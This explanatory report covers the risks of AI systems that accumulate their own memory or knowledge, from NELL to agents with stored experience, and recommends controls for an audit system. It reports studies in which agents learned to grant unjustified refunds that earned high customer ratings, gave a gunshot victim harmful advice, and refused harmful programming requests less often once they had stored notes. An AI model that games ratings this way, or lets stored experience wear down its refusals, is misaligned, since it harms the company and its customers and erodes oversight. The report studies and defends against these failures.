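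Some categories remained inaccurate. NELL classified phrases ending in "layer", such as "cloud layer", as sports team positions, and Mitchell and colleagues write that it had no easy way to detect that most of them are not. They point out that a program learning on its own can detect only whether its beliefs are consistent, not whether they are correct. If what it reads and what it predicts are wrong in the same way, it finds no inconsistency.

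### Language-model agents that store experience

Newer systems often store experience instead of facts. After each task, an agent built on a language model writes a short note on what it did and how well it worked. When a similar task comes up, the agent retrieves the most relevant notes and adds them to its prompt, without changing the model's weights.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" for cases in which an agent changes itself in unintended and harmful ways. In one experiment, a programming agent worked through a set of software problems three times and stored strategies drawn from its attempts. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs. The agent refused 99.4% of these requests without the stored strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of harmful requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

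#### The agent that learned to give refunds

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service. After each round, the agent stored what it had done and the customer's rating. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test queries. Its behaviour remained stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating, and then began to associate refunds with high ratings.

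The rating accurately measured the customer's satisfaction, but not whether the company owed the refund. An audit system could go wrong in the same way if it stored cases as successes whenever nobody objected. Each measurement used only ten queries, and the cause inferred from the logs is unproven. Deleting the one refund from the store and repeating the later rounds would be a good test.

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and ratings that favoured a bad shortcut. In one case, earlier patients had liked being told to relax, and the agent then advised a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Seven language models chose a harmful action in an average of 71.8% of cases when given the history, and in none without it. The researchers wrote the histories to mislead, so the 71.8% figure does not measure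 how often ordinary records have this effect.

Telling the agents that the memories were "for reference only" and that they had to decide independently lowered the rate to 51.4% and raised the programming agent's refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%. This instruction takes almost no effort to add, but most of the problem remains.

#### Harmless experience

The programming agent's strategies came from ordinary software problems, so apparently the stored experience need not be harmful itself. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) tested this with agents built on seven language models. The agents collected experience only from harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household. In the first experiment, they used a fixed set of notes. The researchers then gave them harmful requests and measured the attack success rate, the share of these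 requests that the agents carried out. It rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks. On the browser benchmark, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 50%.

In a second experiment, the agents kept adding notes as they worked, which lengthened their prompts. Because a longer prompt can itself change how a model behaves, the researchers also tested five models with extra instructions of the same length in place of the notes.

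| Attack success on the browser benchmark | No notes | Stored notes | Extra text of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The extra text had little effect, so the content of the notes must explain most of the increase. Claude's five-point increase could be chance on its own, but every model showed an increase. Retrieving more notes for each task made GPT-4o's results worse.

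Zhao and colleagues explain that the notes describe how to complete tasks and hardly ever when to refuse one. They examined the cases in which a note had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most, the agent had followed the note's steps without regard to the situation. But in 18% to 39% of these cases in the household tests, depending on the model, the note had mainly helped the agent produce output in the right format, and the agent's earlier attempt had failed because its format was wrong. Attacks therefore succeeded more often partly because the agent had become more competent, rather than less cautious.

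In another test, the agents also worked on 50 harmful tasks. When the store included refusals of these tasks, the attack success rate rose much less, but GPT-4o completed fewer harmless tasks. When the store contained only harmful tasks the agent had carried out, the rate rose further.

Both studies mostly measure whether agents go along with harmful requests, and several of the models are no longer current. Neither study shows how often a stored note would lead to a wrong audit finding. But an audit agent's notes could easily be one-sided in the same way. Notes on 500 files that passed would mostly describe how to pass a file, with very few describing when to stop and ask.

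### Quarantine and independent evidence

The most direct control is to quarantine each new entry, storing it separately and not using it until it passes a check. NELL's distinction between candidates and beliefs is an early version of this. Gong and colleagues mention a more recent one, MemTX, which separates writing an entry to memory from accepting it as true.

A quarantine works only if the check that ends it catches bad entries. NELL's check was automatic, and the casino spam passed it. NELL could also accept a relation between two things even if their categories were still only candidates, so unconfirmed entries could affect what it accepted. In an audit system, a quarantined entry must not serve as a premise for the engine or appear in the language model's prompts, and the analyst must leave it out of the training data.

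Checking an entry once may not be enough. In another experiment by Shao and colleagues, agents wrote small programs for one task and reused them in a second, riskier one. On average across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, 34.5% with a faulty stored program and 31% with a sound one that the agent applied without the necessary precautions. A review when the programs were stored could have caught only the faulty ones. Each entry therefore needs a statement of where it applies, such as "invoices from registered suppliers only", and a program should check at every use that the case fits this statement.

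Requiring independent evidence can also reduce errors. If two sources each support a false entry 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, both support it only 1% of the time. More than half of NELL's beliefs had support from more than one component, yet a quarter of all its beliefs were wrong, so the components' errors were evidently less than fully independent. NELL's phrase component also treated its evidence as independent. It calculated confidence as 1 − 0.5ᶜ, where *c* is the number of learned phrases that support an entry. Four phrases give 0.94, which was enough for promotion. But if NELL had learned all four from the same wrong belief, they would be little better evidence than one.

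The company should trace each piece of evidence to its origin before counting it. Two summaries of the same email count as one source, while an email and a signed contract count as two unless somebody wrote the contract entry after reading the email.

#### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Agreement between components can even show how accurate they are, without any known answers. Mitchell and colleagues describe a method that requires at least three components, all better than chance, with independent errors. For yes/no questions, two components agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, and they agree on a share a₁₂ of cases, then

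2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

Combining the equations for the three possible pairs gives

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1).

Suppose the first and second components agree on 74% of cases, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so 2p₁ − 1 is 0.8 and the first component is right in 90% of cases.

A version of the method that allows for some shared errors estimated accuracy to within 0.01 of the true value, on average, for 15 NELL categories. But the method fails where an auditor would need it most. If three components all repeat the same wrong entry, they agree on every case, and the formula gives each of them an accuracy of 100%.

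### Provenance, expiry and withdrawal

The other controls depend on provenance, although provenance does not itself prevent errors. NELL stored the source of each belief. *NELL2RDF* (2018), which describes a published version of its knowledge base, lists a separate component for changes based on human feedback, so a user can tell a person's correction from a program's guess. If the system derived an entry from others, the provenance record also needs to include those entries and the version of the rule or model that combined them.

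An expiry date limits how long an unchecked entry can spread. NELL had no way of representing time in its beliefs, so it kept listing a team's former coach as the current one. A derived entry should expire no later than the first of its premises to expire. The argument for expiry rests mostly on common sense rather than experiments, and expiry offers little protection against fast damage. The refund agent changed within ten rounds, long before most expiry dates would have removed the note.

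When somebody finds a bad entry, the system has to withdraw everything that depends on it. Suppose the company's store contains these four entries:

1. Supplier K has a framework contract (from the misread email).
2. K's purchases need no second approval (from entry 1 and clause 4).
3. K's invoice of 12,400 euros was in order (from entry 2).
4. K is a reliable supplier (from entry 3 or, independently, from a credit report).

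When the accountant deletes entry 1, a program removes entry 2 and then entry 3, because neither has any other support. Entry 4 stays because the credit report also supports it. Deleting every entry that relied on entry 1, even indirectly, would also remove sound entries.

If the system had also used K's reliability as a reason to accept the invoice, entries 3 and 4 would support each other even without the credit report. The program avoids this circular support by starting from the original documents and keeping only the entries it can still derive from them.

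Dependencies are harder to trace with a language model, because the system can record which notes were in the prompt but not which of them influenced the answer. When a note is withdrawn, the system should therefore take every answer that had the note in its prompt and either send it to a person or run it again without the note. If the agent has distilled 50 cases into one strategy and one of the cases was wrong, someone has to produce the strategy again from the other 49. If a model was retrained on bad data, the analyst has to go back to the version from before that data and retrain from there.

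NELL's first version could not withdraw beliefs. The later version could, but each round updated only the beliefs directly connected to one that had changed, so a correction took several rounds to reach more distant beliefs. In an audit system, entries waiting for such an update should go back into quarantine. Gong and colleagues note that MemTX records dependencies as well as provenance, information that such repairs need.

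### Sampling the store

An organisation that cannot check every entry can check a random sample. If 300 randomly chosen entries contain no errors, the 3/n limit used earlier for learned rules puts the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. This limit hardly depends on the size of the store, but the number of errors that may remain grows with it. A store of 100,000 entries could still contain up to about 1,000 wrong ones.

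The 1% limit holds only if reviewers recognise every error they see. If they catch 70%, as in the example with planted errors, the limit rises to about 1.4%. They also have to check the entries against the original documents, because entry 2 follows from entry 1 and comparing the two would not reveal an error in entry 1.

A random sample can miss a cluster. If all 200 entries about supplier K are wrong and the other 99,800 are right, a sample of 300 will miss all the wrong ones about 55% of the time. The overall error rate is 0.2%, so the statement that it is below 1% is true, but every decision about K may be wrong. NELL's averages hid the card games in a similar way. They also hid the low precision of its newest beliefs, which was 57% compared with 74% overall.

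The company should therefore separately sample the newest entries, each category and the entries the system uses most often. When reviewers find an error, they should check its source before counting it as one mistake in 300, because the email that produced it may have produced 50 wrong entries.

### The case for letting a system accumulate

NELL also gained a lot from adding to its own knowledge. Starting from roughly 2,000 examples, it produced about 178,000 correct beliefs in 67 days. In the first third of the run, nine out of ten new beliefs were right. It also proposed new relations between its categories, such as which drink goes with which food. After people filtered these proposals, 62 entered the knowledge base and gave NELL new things to look for. Gong and colleagues cite a coding agent that reported better benchmark scores after revising parts of its own program, but they caution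 that better performance does not show that the agent is still safe.

NELL's team did not have time to review every belief the system added. NELL added about 3,600 beliefs a day. At ten seconds each, a person would have needed ten hours a day to review them, but Carlson and colleagues planned for 10 to 15 minutes. At the same speed, reviewing NELL's 117 million beliefs in 2017 would take about 325,000 hours, or some 200 years of full-time work.

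Some entries deserve much more attention than others, because a few seconds spent checking a rule can prevent dozens of wrong entries. NELL's rule component proposed about 66 new rules each time it ran, and people approved 92% of them in a few minutes. They rejected one that would have labeled blogs in the media sector as New York newspapers. Most approved rules added nothing new, but those that did produced about 70 new candidate entries each.

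The payments company can use the same principle. Suppose its system proposes 2,000 entries a week and each takes two minutes to check properly. Checking them all would take almost 67 hours. If only 100 are exemptions, rules or other entries that decide payments, a person can check all of those in 3 hours and 20 minutes. Checking a sample of 300 from the rest, such as alternative spellings of suppliers' names, takes another ten hours. Some wrong spellings will remain in the store, and the system may miss a duplicate invoice because of them. But it cannot exempt supplier K from the second approval until someone has seen the contract.
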